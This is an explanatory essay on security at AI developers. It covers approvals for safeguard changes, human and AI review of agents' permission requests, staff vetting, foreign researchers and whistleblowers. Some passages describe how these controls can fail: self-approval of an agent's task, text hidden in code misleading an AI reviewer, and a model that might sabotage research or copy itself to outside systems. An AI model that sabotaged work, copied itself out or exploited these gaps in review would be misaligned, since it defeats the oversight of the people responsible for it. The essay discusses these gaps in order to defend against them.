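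Two-person approval is better suited to changes that turn off a safeguard. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code behind its security systems, and gives named teams responsibility for the critical parts. A reviewer can reject such a change before it takes effect, but she may miss a line that disables a filter if it is among 2,000 others. A company could keep its safeguard settings in a short separate file so that any change to them stands out.

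Staff will be most tempted to skip the second approval during an outage. If a faulty filter is blocking paying customers, for example, the quickest fix is to turn it off.

### Hundreds of approvals a day

An AI agent may ask for permission far more often than an employee asks for access to model weights. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what AI security most needed, and permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security testing or agent monitoring. RAND had independent reviewers check whether those interests had influenced the recommendations.

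In an invented example, a company's agents make 400 requests a day, and checking each one carefully takes three minutes. One request in 20 is for an action that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Checks a day | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|
| One person checks every request | 400 | 20 hours |
| Two people separately check every request | 800 | 40 hours |
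| Two people separately check only the irreversible requests | 40 | 2 hours |

A single reviewer with six hours available would have 54 seconds for each request, less than a third of the time needed. Two people can easily check just the irreversible requests, but this safeguard depends on the software that identifies them. If the software misses one in 50, two irreversible actions will go ahead unreviewed in a five-day week.

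Reviewers can also get bored. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who sees all 400 a day will encounter one about every 25 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. The company could mix in test requests that look harmful and count how many the reviewer catches. Without such a test, a log full of approvals is weak evidence that anyone read the requests.

Companies also review agents' work afterwards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that at Anthropic, automated monitors filter the activity and people then review about 30 summaries a week. OpenAI uses a model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. People reviewing 30 summaries a week have plenty of time to think about each one, but they can't stop an action that has already happened, and a summary may leave out the detail that mattered.

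### When one party is an AI system

Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to copy a model's weights to another server, then approves the agent's request to do so. The log lists two parties, but one person made both decisions. The approval adds a second person's judgment only if it comes from someone who did not give the agent its task.

An AI system can also be the reviewer. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. Claude doesn't get tired and can read every line. But if Claude also wrote the change, it may miss its own mistake, and text hidden in the code could mislead it. A company can get most of the benefit by letting an AI reviewer block an irreversible action but never counting its approval as one of the two required.

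Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as a distinct kind of insider threat. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) examines how employers' vetting methods might work for AI. Developers' published descriptions of a model could form part of a pre-employment check, and a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could keep records of AI systems' wrongdoing. Such records would be useful but would go out of date quickly, because a company may replace its model within months, whereas an employee remains the same person over many years.

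### The security case for screening

Screening at hiring cannot detect a problem that starts later. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that a Google engineer is believed to have begun stealing AI secrets shortly after a Chinese start-up offered him a senior post. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. His lawyer noted that the charge concerned recording, not stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent (Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*). The engineer had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. A yearly interview about outside contacts might have revealed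 this if he had answered honestly.

Google and OpenAI were screening staff and applicants more closely by June 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. OpenAI trains employees to recognise approaches from spies, who might pose as a friendly stranger at a playground. Gekker and colleagues recommend that government and industry jointly develop, among other things, vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities.

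Spies are probably rare at AI companies too, so most of the people flagged by broad screening would be honest, as would most of those flagged by polygraphs at the weapons laboratories. Screening is easier to justify for the few people who could do the most damage.

### What a private employer may do

A company can't give its own staff security clearances. RAND explains that a federal agency has to sponsor the applicant, whose job must require access to classified information. An engineer who handles only company secrets does not qualify.

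The government's 13 guidelines for granting clearances, which RAND also describes, cover subjects including finances, drug use and psychological conditions. Private employers have less freedom to ask about these subjects. Federal law bars most of them from using polygraphs and restricts the medical examinations they can require of current staff.

California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, also limits staff screening. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a company that hires an outside investigator for certain employment checks must describe the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment.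 His objection is reasonable if the assessment would reveal a source, but the right to a copy also lets an honest applicant find out if the investigator has confused her with someone else.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Energy Secretary and others to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", with which the Energy Department has decades of experience. Just Security suggests that agencies could withhold the sensitive information from companies and give them only a recommendation about access.

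Government vetting would ease the legal problem but would disadvantage the employee, because she might never learn why she lost her access. A weapons worker who loses certification, by contrast, can usually call witnesses before an administrative judge. Government vetting would also give officials influence over staffing at companies they are in dispute with, as they were with Anthropic in 2026.

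### Foreign staff

Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a figure Just Security cites. The figure presumably includes many American citizens, but a company that shut out foreigners would still lose many of its best people.

Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, wants more scrutiny of them. In Mint's *AI national security threat*, she argues that a spy doesn't need to steal a whole model, because just knowing what a company is working on, and with whom, is useful. Such information is valuable, but employees of any nationality could pass it on. Others worry that concern about Chinese spying is increasing xenophobia at technology companies.

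Just Security proposes judging people by their contacts and conduct, as American rules on military exports already allow. Reviewers would look at regular travel to certain countries, business ties, and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. This is fairer than a ban by nationality, but a researcher with parents in Shanghai will still have more contacts to explain than an American-born colleague who is equally likely to sell secrets.

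The effect on foreign staff would also depend on how many jobs the screening covers. Under the same proposal, most employees would need only basic checks. People who test unreleased models for weapons knowledge would need a closer review, and the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would need the strictest.

### Dissent

Monitoring software may have trouble distinguishing a whistleblower from a thief. Either might open documents outside their project, copy them and contact outsiders. The Human Reliability Program's catch-all warning sign, "any unusual conduct", could cover both.

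There seems to be no published evidence that screening has silenced anyone at an AI company. If it did, the company could lose security warnings like those raised at OpenAI. Employees there had warned leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Some came away thinking that managers cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and one source said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

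These objectors wanted tighter controls, so their dissent supported security. One of their complaints was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many unrelated projects. Wilkins reported in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that by mid-2025 the company was limiting who could see or discuss sensitive work. These limits make theft harder, but they also leave fewer people able to notice when another team is cutting corners.

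*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes, including nuclear ones, and sketches three for AI. It lists whistleblower protections as a way to check compliance in only one of the three, which Congress would impose on developers. The other two are voluntary and need these protections at least as much, because they give the government less power to find problems itself.

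A company that screens its staff could reduce the risk of retaliation by not letting managers decide whether to remove the access of employees who have criticised them. It could also let an outside auditor check whether employees who had complained lost their access much more often than their colleagues. If they did, the company would have to explain why.
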